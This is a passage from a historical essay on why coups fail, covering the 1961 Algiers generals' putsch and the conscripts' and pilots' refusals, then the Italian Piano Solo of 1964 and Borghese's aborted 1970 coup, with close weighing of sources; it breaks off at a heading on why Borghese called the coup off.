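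Many officers therefore took any talk of independence as a breach of their own word. Major Hélie de Saint Marc, whose regiment led the putsch, spoke at his trial about the Muslim comrades who had fought and suffered alongside him, and contrasted them with an indifferent mainland France. The officers also saw Algeria as a front in the Cold War. In his proclamation of 22 April, General Maurice Challe asked the troops whether they wanted Algiers and the naval base at Mers el-Kébir to become Soviet bases. Tribune socialiste (1961), the paper of a small left-wing party that opposed the war, reported that Challe had already told a Spanish newspaper in the spring of 1959 that the future of western Europe and its civilisation was at stake in Algeria. He was then commander-in-chief there, and de Gaulle trusted him.

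Grau's account explains why some officers were ready to rebel, but it is less helpful in explaining why most were not, since those officers had fought the same war and could read the same journals.

De Gaulle moved towards Algerian independence in stages. In September 1959 he offered Algerians a choice between independence, integration with France and self-government in association with it. In December 1960 young Muslims demonstrated in Algiers and Oran for an "Algerian Algeria", and about 120 people died in the rioting that followed. The demonstrations were awkward for officers who had believed since 1958 that most Muslims wished to stay French. About 75 per cent of voters approved self-determination in a referendum in January 1961. On 15 March the government decided to open talks with the FLN, and on 11 April de Gaulle told a press conference that decolonisation was French policy.

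The next day, after long hesitation, Challe agreed to lead the revolt. The plotters set it for 20 April, eight days away, and later postponed it by a day. Jouhaud, an air force general like Challe, had been born in Algeria. André Zeller was a former army chief of staff, and Salan was in Spain. All four had retired, so none had troops under his command. According to Vaïsse's *1961 : Alger, le Putsch* (1983), they aimed to win over the whole army and block the talks due to take place at Evian.

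### The night of 21–22 April

The plotters planned first to take Algiers, Oran and Constantine, the main cities of French Algeria. Paratroopers would then land on airfields in mainland France, in an operation under Colonel Antoine Argoud, while other units moved on Paris from the woods outside the city. In his first statement, Challe reserved the right to extend the revolt to the mainland. According to Mitsuishi, citing the historian Alistair Horne, Challe had not worked out what would follow after the military operation.

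Late on Friday 21 April the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment, a Foreign Legion unit of between 1,000 and 1,200 men, left its base at Zéralda, 30 kilometres from Algiers. General Fernand Gambiez, the commander-in-chief, met the column on the road and tried to block it with his official car. The legionnaires tipped the car into a ditch and arrested him. In the city they arrested Jean Morin, the head of the civil government, and Robert Buron, the minister of public works, who was asleep in his hotel. Morin had already warned Paris. By three in the morning the regiment held the main public buildings. At the Ouled Fayet transmitter a legionnaire shot dead Sergeant Pierre Brillant, who was defending it. Some accounts list Brillant's death as the only one of the putsch, while the Global Nonviolent Action Database records at least three people killed by the rebels.

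At seven in the morning, people in Algiers heard on the radio that the army had taken control of Algeria and the Sahara. The regiment that had taken the city made up about a quarter of one per cent of the army in Algeria. The broadcast was an attempt at what Singh calls "making a fact", which means convincing the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded so that they go along with it.

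The units that actively joined included a second Legion parachute regiment, a Legion cavalry regiment and two other parachute regiments. These were among the best troops in Algeria, but most soldiers who served there were conscripts. They made up 1.2 million of the roughly two million soldiers France sent between 1954 and 1962, as Brazzoduro notes in *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie*. Conscripts served for 24 to 30 months, or longer, and many counted the days until their release. Horne adds that ordinary regiments resented the paratroopers, who looked down on them, won most of the medals and attracted most of the women.

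European civilians in Algiers were mostly delighted. A Swiss diplomat's report in the Dodis collection describes thousands of people applauding as the rebels released imprisoned settler bombers and the murderers of a lawyer named Popie. The Algiers police also sided with the revolt. Unlike Kapp in Berlin, Challe had the support of most of the European public around him, but he made little use of it. The generals did not coordinate their plans with the settler militants, and Salan refused to arm the militants when he arrived on Sunday.

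### The commanders who held back

Only one area commander had offered to join before the revolt began. Horne thought the four generals had overrated their influence over serving officers, who still had careers to lose. This fits Singh's finding in Ghana that officers mostly joined the side they expected to win. Challe had a reputation, but he couldn't promote officers or order them to follow him unless the revolt succeeded.

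The commander at Oran refused to join the putsch. General Michel Gouraud at Constantine also refused at first, but he then joined Challe, and a court later convicted him for it. By Monday Challe could see that the support from Constantine was not sincere. Further south, General Philippe Ginestet kept the 13th Light Infantry Division, including its Foreign Legion units, loyal to Paris. The navy stayed neutral from Saturday. The air force looked more promising, because Challe and Jouhaud had both come from it and Challe trusted one of its senior generals, Jean-Louis Nicot.

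A gendarmerie captain at Constantine, whose recollections appear in Force Publique's *Alger ne repond plus* (2023), tried to track each regiment's allegiance. He sent messages to every company in a code that used red for regiments that had joined the putsch and blue for those still loyal to Paris. He concluded that all the Legion and parachute units were red, and that in the other units the officers were divided and the men were "franchement hostile" to the putsch. His first conclusion was too sweeping, as Ginestet's legionnaires show. Mitsuishi also reports that two parachute regiments in the Oran district refused to advance when Challe told them to take control there. The second conclusion matters more, because it suggests that a colonel's allegiance was a poor guide to what his regiment would do.

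Some colonels did promise Challe their support. The 27th Dragoons, the 94th Infantry, the 7th Algerian Tirailleurs and several marine infantry units seemed to be on his side at first, but none took an active part. Their senior officers may have spoken only for themselves, or they may have intended to keep their promises only if others did. A commander with a high threshold for joining has good reason to promise support by telephone and then do nothing.

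Many other generals declared for neither side. Career officers were asking themselves whom they had to obey, according to *Marius Loris-Rodionoff, Désobéir en guerre d'Algérie* (Sacriste, 2024), a review of a recent history of authority in the army. Some may have agreed with Challe's aims but doubted his chances. Others wanted to avoid a civil war inside an army that was already fighting the FLN. Their reasons made no immediate difference to Challe, who held one city and needed the rest of the army to join him.

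On Sunday morning, before de Gaulle had spoken to the troops, Challe counted the units he could fully rely on and found none outside Algiers and the area around it. Salan arrived from Madrid towards midday. Ramón Serrano Suñer, one of Franco's former foreign ministers, had seen him off at the airport and told him the affair was lost because the generals in Algiers had killed neither Morin nor Gambiez. Franco, he said, would not have hesitated.

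### The failed plot in Paris

About 1,800 lightly equipped paratroopers were waiting in the Orléans forest, and another 400 in the woods at Rambouillet. They were to join up with tanks from Rambouillet, enter Paris in three columns and occupy government buildings, including the Élysée Palace, the president's residence. The police arrested their leader, General Jacques Faure, early on Saturday, along with six other officers and several civilians, after the intelligence service had warned the government. The interior minister, Roger Frey, directed the police operation.

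Nobody was left to give the men in the woods their orders. According to Horne, a detachment of gendarmes eventually arrived and told them to disperse, and they obeyed "like sheep". This part of the coup failed because of good intelligence and quick arrests, so its failure is weak evidence of whether the paratroopers would have refused to march on the capital. The failure did affect the rest of the plan, though. An anarchist editorial from the time, reprinted as La Presse anarchiste's *Editorial* (2013), argued that simultaneous action in Paris and Algiers would certainly have succeeded if the government had not known of the plans. "Certainly" is too strong, but a government under attack in its own offices would have found it much harder to broadcast.

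At a cabinet meeting on Saturday afternoon, de Gaulle told his ministers that what was serious about the affair was that it was not serious. But the government doubted the loyalty of two divisions stationed in Germany, and even of the gendarmerie and the riot police. On Sunday old Sherman tanks took up positions around the National Assembly and the ministries, and some broke down. Horne thought nothing could have stopped Challe's paratroopers if they had landed that day.

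### What de Gaulle said, and who heard it

De Gaulle spoke on television and radio at 8 p.m. on Sunday 23 April, for six minutes and seventeen seconds. He was seventy years old and wore his wartime uniform. He said the new power in Algiers appeared to be "a quartet of retired generals" but was in reality a group of partisan, ambitious and fanatical officers. He ordered the use of all means to bar their way, and forbade every French person, and "first of all any soldier", to carry out any of their orders. He announced that he was taking emergency powers under Article 16 of the constitution, which he kept for five months. He ended by asking the French to help him.

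The most unusual part of the speech was its ban on obeying the rebel generals. Horne considered this the first time in the French army's history that a head of state had appealed directly to the troops over the heads of their rebellious superiors. A conscript normally has to assume that his lieutenant's orders are lawful, and he risks prison if he acts otherwise. After the speech, he could refuse them and say that he was obeying the president. According to the anarchist editorial, which was unsympathetic to de Gaulle, the speech made the conscripts' spontaneous opposition legal. De Gaulle told half a million soldiers not to serve Challe, whereas in 1920 Arnold Brecht had to work out for himself that nobody had told him to serve Kapp.

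The speech also influenced officers. It gave those who had been wavering what Horne calls a welcome excuse, an order they could cite to Challe, to their colleagues and later to a court.

In terms of the coordination game, de Gaulle lowered people's thresholds for refusal, because refusing an illegal order is less dangerous than mutiny and takes fewer companions. He also made the ban common knowledge among the conscripts and their captains. By calling the rebels a quartet and a group, he suggested that very few had joined. This was closer to the truth than the announcement on Radio Algiers, though both served to influence what people believed about the coup's support.

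The rebels held every radio station and newspaper in Algeria, but they did not jam broadcasts from outside. Radio Monte-Carlo, which soldiers could pick up in Algeria, repeated de Gaulle's speech every hour. Many soldiers had their own radios. Older valve radios were heavy and fragile and usually stayed at home, but the transistor sets that went on sale in France in 1956 ran on torch batteries for up to six months. Sales boomed in 1959 and 1960. Brazzoduro describes how non-commissioned officers bought their own, while private soldiers pooled their money for one and played it in the kitchens and common rooms. The army's newspaper for the troops carried special offers on the sets. Other people copied out the speech and distributed it as leaflets.

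Mitsuishi also credits de Gaulle with having thousands of transistor radios issued to the troops some weeks before the speech, as the first step in a plan to reach them if their officers rebelled. The story comes from Frederick Forsyth's thriller *The Day of the Jackal*. Mitsuishi concedes that Forsyth mixes fact and fiction but accepts the distribution as fact because of a photograph in Horne's book. A photograph of soldiers with radios cannot show why they had them. Brazzoduro's account of ordinary purchases is enough to explain the radios, and such a plan would also have required de Gaulle to foresee that the plotters would forget to jam the signal.

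The plotters had tried to win over the conscripts by radio, promising them shorter service, so they evidently understood that the men's attitude mattered. But de Gaulle could make a more convincing offer, because a soldier who wanted to go home had more to hope for from peace talks than from a revolt to prevent them.

### What the conscripts and pilots did

Most conscripts who opposed the putsch did so by staying in their barracks, but some went further. In *L'insoumission pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, Loris Rodionoff (2023) describes regiments in which the men locked up their officers and others in which they collectively refused orders.

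| Form | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in barracks | Most loyal conscripts stayed in their quarters and disobeyed the plotters' orders | Global Nonviolent Action Database |
| Detaining officers | Men mutinied against putschist officers at Kerba; a conscript, Serge Pauthe, described the arrest of his regiment's captains | Loris Rodionoff |
| Obstructing work | Soldiers lost orders and documents and slowed down transport | Global Nonviolent Action Database |
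| Cutting communications | Signallers refused to pass messages between rebel units | Mitsuishi |
| Replacing commanders | Soldiers set up committees to run their regiments; at least one man circulated a petition of loyalty | Global Nonviolent Action Database |
| Using or threatening force | Someone threw a hand grenade into the command post of a colonel who had joined the revolt | Mitsuishi |
| Removing or grounding aircraft | Pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter planes out of Algeria; others feigned mechanical faults | Global Nonviolent Action Database |

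Soldiers also painted slogans on barracks walls and roofs, warning the rebels not to count on the ranks. A photograph from the Hussein-Dey air base shows the slogan "Le contingent ne marche pas", roughly "the conscripts aren't having it".

These reports are detailed but not very independent. The Global Nonviolent Action Database relies partly on Gene Sharp, a theorist who argued throughout his career that unarmed populations can defeat coups, and Mitsuishi translated one of Sharp's books into Japanese. *Case Study*, by Choose Democracy, an American group that campaigns against coups, tells much the same story, but it attributes the misplaced orders to mid-level officers, whereas the Database attributes them to soldiers. Losing an order is a quiet way to refuse it, and people can easily credit it afterwards to whichever group they admire. Loris Rodionoff's examples come from conscripts' letters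 and memoirs, so they are better evidence that particular refusals took place, but they cannot show how common such refusals were. Neither he nor the Database estimates how many conscripts refused.

The conscripts of 1961 had not been rebellious. Loris Rodionoff cites an estimate by the historian Tramor Quemeneur that about 10,000 men evaded the draft during the whole Algerian war, or between three and five in every thousand. Nearly all the rest went when called up, and most obeyed orders while in Algeria. In April they refused a particular set of orders, which might have kept them there indefinitely and which the president had forbidden them to follow. But the putsch ruined the army's standing with its conscripts, and disobedience rose sharply over the following months.

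Career soldiers also refused to obey. On 6 May the left-wing party behind Tribune socialiste published a statement of solidarity with the conscripts who had disobeyed illegal orders, and it also thanked the regulars who had done so. The party was hostile to the war, so it had little reason to flatter professional officers.

The pilots' refusal had the most direct military effect. At the start of the revolt Challe had 45 Noratlas aircraft, the standard French military transport, and two regiments of other transport planes. By Monday morning so many had left for France that he thought an invasion of the mainland physically impossible. By Tuesday, Mitsuishi says, no troop-carrying aircraft were left in Algeria. The Database's figure of "more than half" is lower, but it includes fighters. Nicot, the air force general whom Challe had trusted, was later among those punished for the revolt, so the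 crews seem to have left without his encouragement. A few dozen pilots could have this effect because the plotters could not replace the aircraft they flew away, whereas in an army of half a million Challe would hardly notice conscripts staying in their barracks until thousands had done it.

What prompted the pilots to leave is less clear. If Challe knew by Monday morning that an invasion was impossible, many of the planes must have left in the night after de Gaulle's speech, or even before he spoke.

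### Runways and a one-hour strike in France

Three hours after de Gaulle's broadcast, Prime Minister Michel Debré warned on air that paratroopers from Algeria might land at any moment. He closed the airports around Paris. He said that when the sirens sounded, people should go to the airfields on foot or by car and convince the misled soldiers that they were making a grave mistake. Hundreds of people went and prepared vehicles to block the runways. No planes came, so it is not known whether the legionnaires would have listened.

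Over the weekend, political parties and trade unions had held mass meetings and called for a one-hour general strike. It took place at five o'clock on Monday afternoon, and about ten million workers took part, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. According to the anarchist editorial, the strike succeeded more because of de Gaulle's firmness than because of the unions' appeals. If so, the government helped bring about this strike, as it had in 1920, when the call to strike went out under ministers' names.

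In other respects the two strikes had little in common. The German strike paralysed the city Kapp was trying to govern, but the French strikers were across the Mediterranean from Challe, and an hour's stoppage in Lyon or Lille deprived him of nothing. They were warning him what he would face if he crossed the sea. By Monday afternoon he had already lost the aircraft he needed to cross. The plotters had also found less sympathy in mainland France than they had counted on. The strike can therefore have contributed little to the collapse in Algiers, except perhaps by discouraging anyone there who still hoped that the mainland would rise in their favour.

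The government applied more direct pressure with a blockade. On Monday it stopped shipping and money transfers to Algeria, which depended on the mainland for both. The blockade had only about two days to work, and shortages would have taken weeks. Civil servants in Algiers had a faster effect by hiding files or staying away from their offices, while some senior officials resigned to avoid appearing to support the revolt.

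### The collapse in Algiers

Challe decided on Tuesday morning that the revolt had failed, though he carried on until the end of the day. French technicians exploded an atomic device in the Sahara at six that morning. The test was part of an existing programme, but the government appears to have brought it forward to keep the bomb out of the rebels' hands. By evening the Algiers police had changed sides.

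De Gaulle had just persuaded a great many soldiers to disobey the plotters, but when he ordered loyal troops that same evening to open fire on the rebels, none did. Loyal units often withdrew when the two sides came close. The same reluctance to shoot had let the Ehrhardt Brigade into Berlin in 1920, and in Algiers it affected both sides. It hurt the government less than it had in 1920 because de Gaulle only needed the revolt to stop spreading, and by Tuesday it had.

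Around midnight the four generals appeared on the balcony of the government building, above the square where crowds had cheered in 1958. The microphone failed, and they went back inside without speaking. Challe flew to Paris on Wednesday morning to give himself up. The other three went into hiding, and Salan and Jouhaud later led a terrorist organisation, the OAS. On Thursday the men of the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment blew up their barracks, fired their remaining ammunition and left Zéralda singing Édith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien".

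### Had the officers already decided the matter?

Louis Terrenoire, the information minister, called the outcome a "victory of transistors". He had an interest in saying so, because he was crediting the victory to his own president's broadcast. Brazzoduro thinks the phrase excessive but allows that it conveys some of the gravity of the moment and the novelty of transistor radios.

The timing supports his doubt, because the revolt had already suffered setbacks that the speech cannot have caused. When de Gaulle began to speak, the revolt was almost two days old. The Paris plot had failed on Saturday, the navy and Oran had refused to join, and Challe already knew that he could rely only on the troops around Algiers.

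Maurice Vaïsse, who was in Algiers during the putsch and has written about it for some forty years, also emphasises the people at the top. He drew on newly declassified archives for *Comment de Gaulle fit échouer le putsch d'Alger* (2011), whose title, "How de Gaulle made the Algiers putsch fail", clearly gives de Gaulle the leading role. In *The Algiers Putsch* (2021), written with archives previously closed to him, he says his new findings concern the generals' behaviour and de Gaulle's role. This emphasis counts against the view that the generals all followed Challe until their own men stopped them, but it does not make the conscripts unimportant, since much of what de Gaulle did was speak to them.

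The historian Frédéric Guelton has used the archives of the military regions to make a related argument, that officers largely failed to commit themselves. A review by the Académie des sciences d'outre-mer (2016) objects that he did not use the unit diaries of the captains who served in Algeria. The objection is a good one, because a regional headquarters files what generals and colonels report to it, and a colonel whose men had just shut him in his office might not report that. The regional archives therefore tend to make officers look decisive. Conscripts' memoirs tend to make conscripts look decisive, because the men who wrote them saw only their own barracks and knew nothing of Challe's telephone calls.

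There are also two reasons to think the outcome was still open on Sunday evening. First, the commanders who were waiting had not yet refused, and Gouraud's change of mind shows that a refusal could be withdrawn. The journalist Alexander Werth, writing a few years later, recalled that on Saturday the revolt seemed to be growing and reaching Constantine and Oran. Second, Challe still had most of his transport planes for at least part of the weekend, and a successful landing near Paris would have changed every other commander's estimate of who was going to win.

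The second reason is that the officers' hesitation may have been partly about the conscripts. The captain at Constantine says that the troops were hostile "very quickly", and he describes men listening to their radios even in the mountains and resenting the prospect of being stuck in Algeria. He was writing long afterwards and knew that the putsch had failed, but the anarchist editorial, from 1961, also describes an opposition that existed before the speech made it legal. A colonel who could see this mood had to wonder whether his regiment would follow him, and if he stayed out of the putsch for that reason, his men had influenced the outcome before any of them disobeyed an order. Nobody has shown how many colonels reasoned this way. Horne thought the four leaders had not considered how the ranks would react.

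The plan was to bring over the whole army within a day or two, and by Sunday morning the commanders had probably defeated it by failing to move, but the revolt was not yet defeated. Challe still had Algiers, a cheering European population and several of the army's best regiments, and the government could not get its own troops to fire on him. He might have held out for weeks, and the Evian talks, which he had rebelled to prevent, could hardly have opened while he did. De Gaulle's speech, the pilots and the conscripts denied him that time. After Sunday night, any commander still thinking of joining had to consider that his men had heard the president forbid it, and that the planes he would need to reach France were leaving.

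## Italy, 1964 and 1970: the Piano Solo and the Borghese coup

The two Italian plots stopped much earlier than General Challe's coup. He had sent out his regiments before he learned who would refuse to follow, whereas the Italian plotters had not yet asked most people to do anything. General Giovanni de Lorenzo's 1964 plan, the Piano Solo, was never carried out, and Junio Valerio Borghese sent his men home in December 1970 after a few hours. Refusals are therefore hard to find in either case, but the plans show whose refusal the planners expected.

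### The coalition crisis of 1964

In December 1963 the Christian Democrat Aldo Moro formed a government with the Socialist Party. The Socialists took five ministries, and their budget minister, Antonio Giolitti, wanted far-reaching economic reforms. The president of the republic, Antonio Segni, came from Moro's party but thought the alliance would ruin the country and open the way for the Communists. Giannantoni's *Il “Piano Solo” fu deciso dal Quirinale prigioniero dei fantasmi anti-comunisti*, which summarises the historian Mimmo Franzinelli's archival study, describes Segni as so frightened that he pictured Cossacks near St Peter's Square.

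Moro resigned on 26 June 1964, a day after losing a vote on money for private schools, and Segni had to find the next government. He preferred one of Christian Democrats alone, followed by early elections. The governor of the Bank of Italy, the president of the Senate and the employers' federation agreed. But Segni remembered 1960, when a Christian Democratic government that relied on neo-fascist votes had fallen after mass protests that began in Genoa. He expected the Communists to fill the streets again if he imposed a government of the right.

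### What de Lorenzo planned

De Lorenzo had run the military intelligence service, SIFAR, until 1962 and then took command of the Carabinieri. The plan was called "Solo" ("alone") because only his men would take part. Segni had first looked to the interior minister, Paolo Emilio Taviani. On a state visit to Paris in February 1964, Segni admired how special police units dealt with student unrest, and when he came home he called in Taviani to tell him about it. According to Giannantoni, Taviani was unmoved, and Segni turned to de Lorenzo. Giannantoni later lists Taviani among the people who supported de Lorenzo's work, so it is doubtful that his response counts as an elite refusal, though nothing else in the affair comes closer to one.

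The commanders of the Carabinieri's northern, central and southern divisions each drafted a plan for their own area. De Lorenzo left out the police, although they had more experience of public order. He said that in disturbances they "perhaps gave us more trouble than anything else". He also told nothing to the prefects, who represented the government in the provinces. He considered the existing emergency plans out of date. According to Giannantoni, parliament had to approve those plans before anyone could use them, which would have taken time.

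In Rome, the carabinieri were to take control of strategic points and of the Communist and Socialist headquarters, according to the French article *Le « Plan Solo »*. The Socialists had been in government until June and were negotiating to return. A separate plan was to occupy the state broadcaster, RAI, rapidly. Another was for a new mechanised brigade of 6,500 men and 130 tanks to step in if there were disorders.

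The carabinieri would also round up people whom SIFAR considered subversive and send them to Capo Marargiu in Sardinia, where the secret anti-communist network Gladio trained. SIFAR's register held 731 names, most of them members of the Communist Party or of the largest trade union federation. Franzinelli has identified some of those listed, including the union leader Luciano Lama, the writer Pier Paolo Pasolini and the film director Gillo Pontecorvo.

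De Lorenzo evidently did not want to depend on policemen or prefects, though a lawful emergency would have required their cooperation. He also meant to remove the people who could have called a general strike. Because he planned to use a single force under one commander, far fewer people had to consent, but he still needed thousands of carabinieri to make the arrests.

### What the inquiries could and could not find

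The journalists Eugenio Scalfari and Lino Jannuzzi first made the plan public on 14 May 1967, in the magazine *L'Espresso*. A parliamentary inquiry followed, led by the deputy Giuseppe Alessi. L'Unità (1991) reported that the inquiry never obtained the full text of the plan or of three earlier official reports, because the government had blacked out passages on grounds of secrecy. Antonio Podda, a former deputy head of the secret service, said that Francesco Cossiga, then an under-secretary at the defence ministry, had proposed the cuts and had them made once the prime minister's office approved.

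Giulio Andreotti, who had been defence minister in 1964, declassified the papers as prime minister in October 1990. Members of a parliamentary commission on terrorism and massacres read the handwritten plan the following January. Andreotti's government said in 1990 that it could no longer find the detention list, and another government said the same in 1999. The 1999 government handed over only two fragments, a list of eleven names that the Bergamo police had given the local carabinieri on 4 July 1964 and an undated extract of 44 names from SIFAR's register, nine of them members of parliament.

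Manca, Mantica and Fragalà (2000), in *Il Piano Solo e la teoria del golpe negli anni Sessanta*, argue that nobody can find the detention list because it never existed. All three were right-wing members of the commission, writing in their own names. They think people have confused the list with SIFAR's register, which dated from 1952 and still included people who had died, because nobody had updated it since 1957. But they also call the register a detention list in the making, and report that SIFAR sent it to the Carabinieri divisions in April 1964 and that the Carabinieri command sent copies to local commands and police headquarters in June and July. This leaves a fairly narrow disagreement about whether anyone had turned a list of suspects into a final list of people to arrest.

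They also find it close to grotesque that no complete copy of the register survives, since so many offices had one. Giannantoni thinks people made the lists disappear on purpose. Their disappearance is suspicious, but it would protect the compilers of an illegal blacklist as well as the planners of a coup, so it does little to show whether the people behind the lists were planning one.

### A coup, a public-order plan or a threat

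*L'Unità*, a newspaper founded by the Communist Party, presented this unreservedly as a coup plan. Its *È l'ora X, occupate tutte le città* (1991) described 20,000 carabinieri ready to act, with orders to prevent protest and resistance by every means. Its reporters wrote that thousands would have died. They gave the date as "probably" 14 July 1964. The inquiries and historians have described no document ordering the operation to begin on that day or any other. The coup reading also lacks a plotter who meant to take power, since De Lorenzo had no government to proclaim and Segni was already head of state.

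Others read the Piano Solo as a plan for keeping order. Manca and colleagues point out that in 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the police chief Angelo Vicari had issued an emergency plan that also provided for detaining dangerous people. Franzinelli agrees that de Lorenzo's plan grew out of Vicari's. According to Manca and colleagues, de Lorenzo's plan never assigned units to make the arrests, so nobody could have carried it out. Cossiga, who had collected the plan from the Carabinieri headquarters, testified in 1999 that it was a sketch, just notes on squared paper with no lists attached. Andreotti said in court that the plan had no real importance. Both men had held office during the scandal and were playing it down, and Cossiga may have helped to censor the documents himself.

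A larger weakness of the public-order reading is that Italy had little unrest that summer apart from union demonstrations. Franzinelli's evidence suggests that Segni wanted protection against the protests that would follow if he replaced the centre-left coalition with a right-wing government. A police plan for that purpose could have supported a soft coup. *Le « Plan Solo »* concludes that it was mainly a defensive public-safety plan with some unconstitutional elements. The clearest would have been the arrest of members of parliament, which under the constitution normally required their chamber's consent.

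Franzinelli concludes, and Giannantoni agrees, that the plan was above all an "instrument of pressure". By this account, Segni could negotiate with the parties while they wondered what he and de Lorenzo were discussing. *Le « Plan Solo »* also treats the plan as useful to Segni in the talks. The coalition parties renewed their agreement on 17 July, and Moro formed his second government on 22 July with a weaker reform programme.

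There is some evidence that the threat reached the people it was meant to frighten. On 7 August, Segni quarrelled with the foreign minister, Giuseppe Saragat, over diplomatic appointments. Segni said that he respected the republic, and Saragat replied by asking about the dangers of the government crisis and Segni's "plots with the carabinieri". Segni collapsed with a stroke a moment later and eventually resigned. According to Giannantoni, a SIFAR agent recorded Saragat's words. So at least one senior politician suspected something within weeks, although Manca and colleagues say that the rumours of military unrest left no trace at the time.

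It is harder to show that the threat changed the outcome. The Socialists' enthusiasm for reform was already fading, and the treasury minister had warned in May that the economy was near collapse. Segni did not get what he wanted, since Moro came back and the Socialists stayed in government. The American government and Pope Paul VI both favoured the coalition as a way to keep the Communists out. The threat probably still helped the coalition's opponents weaken its programme.

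Segni's son Mario still rejects the whole story and called his book about it "the mother of all fake news". Pagano (2021), in *Piano Solo, quando si cominciò a perdere il senso dello Stato*, found it interesting as a son's testimony but saw nothing in it that refuted Franzinelli. Franzinelli's reading is the best supported of the three because it explains both the detailed preparations and the absence of any order to act.

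### Borghese's National Front

Unlike Segni, who had the Carabinieri behind him, Borghese had to win over the armed forces from outside. He had commanded the Decima MAS, a naval special unit, and fought on beside the Germans after Italy's armistice with the Allies in 1943. After the war he received an amnesty for collaboration and became honorary president of the neo-fascist Italian Social Movement. In September 1968 he founded the National Front in Rome, with former soldiers of Mussolini's last republic among its first members. *Un colpo di stato mancato* (Tonietto, 2016) uses court files, secret service papers and American telegrams to reconstruct what followed.

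The Front wanted a strong state and a government without political parties. It appeared after the Communists made gains in the 1968 election, at the start of the largest wave of protest in the republic's history. Part of the Italian right had taken up the theory of "revolutionary war", partly from the French officers whose ideas had also shaped the Algiers putsch. Right-wing extremists believed riots and bombings blamed on the left would make the public demand order and so bring in the army.

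Borghese's plan followed the same logic. His followers would seize a few buildings and start disturbances in Rome to bring about what the investigating judge later called the "decisive and long-awaited intervention of the military". In terms of thresholds, the Front would move first and the commanders would follow. Challe had tried something similar in Algiers with a thousand legionnaires and a radio station. Borghese had mostly civilians and retired officers, so a hesitant general would have learned much less about the coup's strength from his first move.

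Late in 1969 the Front set up a secret branch, "Group B", to collect weapons and recruit men for violent work. It made agreements with two neo-fascist organisations, Ordine Nuovo and Avanguardia Nazionale. In Genoa, about forty people from business circles expressed support. Former members of the Sicilian mafia later testified that Borghese's people had asked the mafia for gunmen to accompany the right-wingers sent to replace the prefects. In return, Borghese offered an amnesty and help with pending trials.

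The Front was not good at keeping secrets. In early August 1970 one of the plotters asked an American businessman in Rome whether Washington would recognise the new regime. Tonietto identifies the businessman as Hugh Fenwich, an engineer who represented the Republican Party in Italy. Fenwich went to the American ambassador, Graham Martin, who reported to Washington on 7 August that a coup might come within days. Martin thought that even a failed attempt was dangerous, because it could push Italian politics to the left. He sent Borghese a message that the plan would not succeed, and suggested the code word "not tonight, Josephine", a phrase associated with Borghese's relative Napoleon.

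Martin also told the head of the SID, as Italy's military secret service was now called. The SID head informed the defence minister, who told Saragat, by now president. Rome's police reported on the plot again on 17 November. The Italian state therefore had several warnings, the first four months in advance.

### The night of 7–8 December 1970

Most of what follows comes from the investigating judge Filippo Fiore's 1975 order sending 78 people to trial, as reported by Tonietto. The main targets were the Interior Ministry and the Defence Ministry. Other groups would take RAI, the power stations and the telephone exchanges. Borghese had a proclamation ready. His programme kept Italy in NATO and included sending an envoy to Washington to discuss Italian troops for Vietnam, and asking for a loan.

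On the afternoon of Monday 7 December, men from Avanguardia Nazionale led by Stefano Delle Chiaie got into the Interior Ministry's armoury with the help of an officer of the guard and prepared the roughly 200 submachine guns stored there. In the evening a second group arrived from Rieti, north-east of Rome, to speed up the work and take over the ministry's radio and telephone centre. By about midnight a lorry loaded with guns was ready to leave.

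Borghese waited in an office with a small group that included a retired air force general, a serving air force colonel and a captain of the Carabinieri. Remo Orlandini, a builder and Borghese's deputy, directed the groups across the city from his construction yard. Former paratroopers sat in a gymnasium waiting for weapons and orders. Colonel Luciano Berti, director of the forestry guards' school at Cittaducale, near Rieti, was driving towards Rome with 197 armed men from the school, probably to occupy the RAI studios. Two air force officers were to collect the head of the air force, General Duilio Fanali, whose support would get the plotters into the Defence Ministry.

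Shortly after one in the morning Borghese took a telephone call, then told his companions that the operation was off because a "group of officers" who should have opened the Defence Ministry's gate from inside had not cooperated. When they pressed him to explain, he would say only that he had obeyed "superior orders". The forestry guards turned back a few hundred metres from RAI. The lorry was harder to contact, but it returned to the ministry, and the men put back all the guns except a Beretta submachine gun, which one of them kept.

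### What rests on documents and what on memory

The stolen gun is the best physical evidence from the night. In 1973 Antonio Labruna, a captain in the SID, pretended to sympathise with the plotters and began taping his conversations with Orlandini. Orlandini said he had arranged for a copy of the missing Beretta. When magistrates inspected the armoury with technicians from the manufacturer, they found a counterfeit weapon whose serial numbers did not match. This confirmed that Orlandini knew what had happened in the ministry, although it did not confirm everything else he said.

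The courts eventually acquitted everyone, and the appeal judges described the night as a gathering of "four or five men in their sixties". But the trial court never had all the evidence. Before the SID sent its findings to the magistrates in 1974, officers removed passages about senior figures, including Licio Gelli, the future head of the secret masonic lodge P2, and an admiral who later headed the navy. Labruna kept copies of the tapes and gave them to a magistrate in Milan in the early 1990s.

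Nine left-wing members of the commission on massacres used this material in a paper published by both houses of parliament. They quote witnesses who told magistrates, mostly in the 1990s, that men had gathered that night in several other parts of Italy. One man, who was meant to become police chief of Venice, flushed his papers down the toilet when the recall came. Another waited with seventeen others by a level crossing near Lake Trasimeno until four or five in the morning.

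| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The American embassy knew of a plot in August 1970 | Its own telegrams | Strong |
| Plotters entered the Interior Ministry's armoury | Orlandini's tapes and the counterfeit gun | Strong |
| Armed forestry guards drove towards RAI | Fiore's order of 1975, with an inventory of their weapons | Fairly strong |
| Men assembled in Venice, Verona, Umbria and Reggio Calabria | Several witnesses, more than twenty years later | Moderate |
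| Mafia gunmen were waiting to kill the police chief | A taped conversation of 1974 | Weak |
| Gelli was to capture President Saragat | The same group of informants, partly hearsay | Weak |

The transcript shows why the claim about Gelli is weak. The informant who named him said Orlandini would have to confirm it, and didn't know whether the capture was to take place at Saragat's home or the presidential palace, or who had given Gelli his palace pass. The SID evidently thought the claim important enough to hide, but it might have hidden even a false story if it embarrassed powerful people.

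The later testimony also has weaknesses. Enzo Ferro, a conscript at Verona, remembered the mobilisation happening on a Saturday night, but 7 December 1970 was a Monday. He put the recall at about half past one, and a witness from Reggio Calabria said he went home at nearly two. Both times fit a call to Borghese shortly after one, but by the 1990s anyone who had followed the case could have known when the coup ended.

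### Why Borghese called it off

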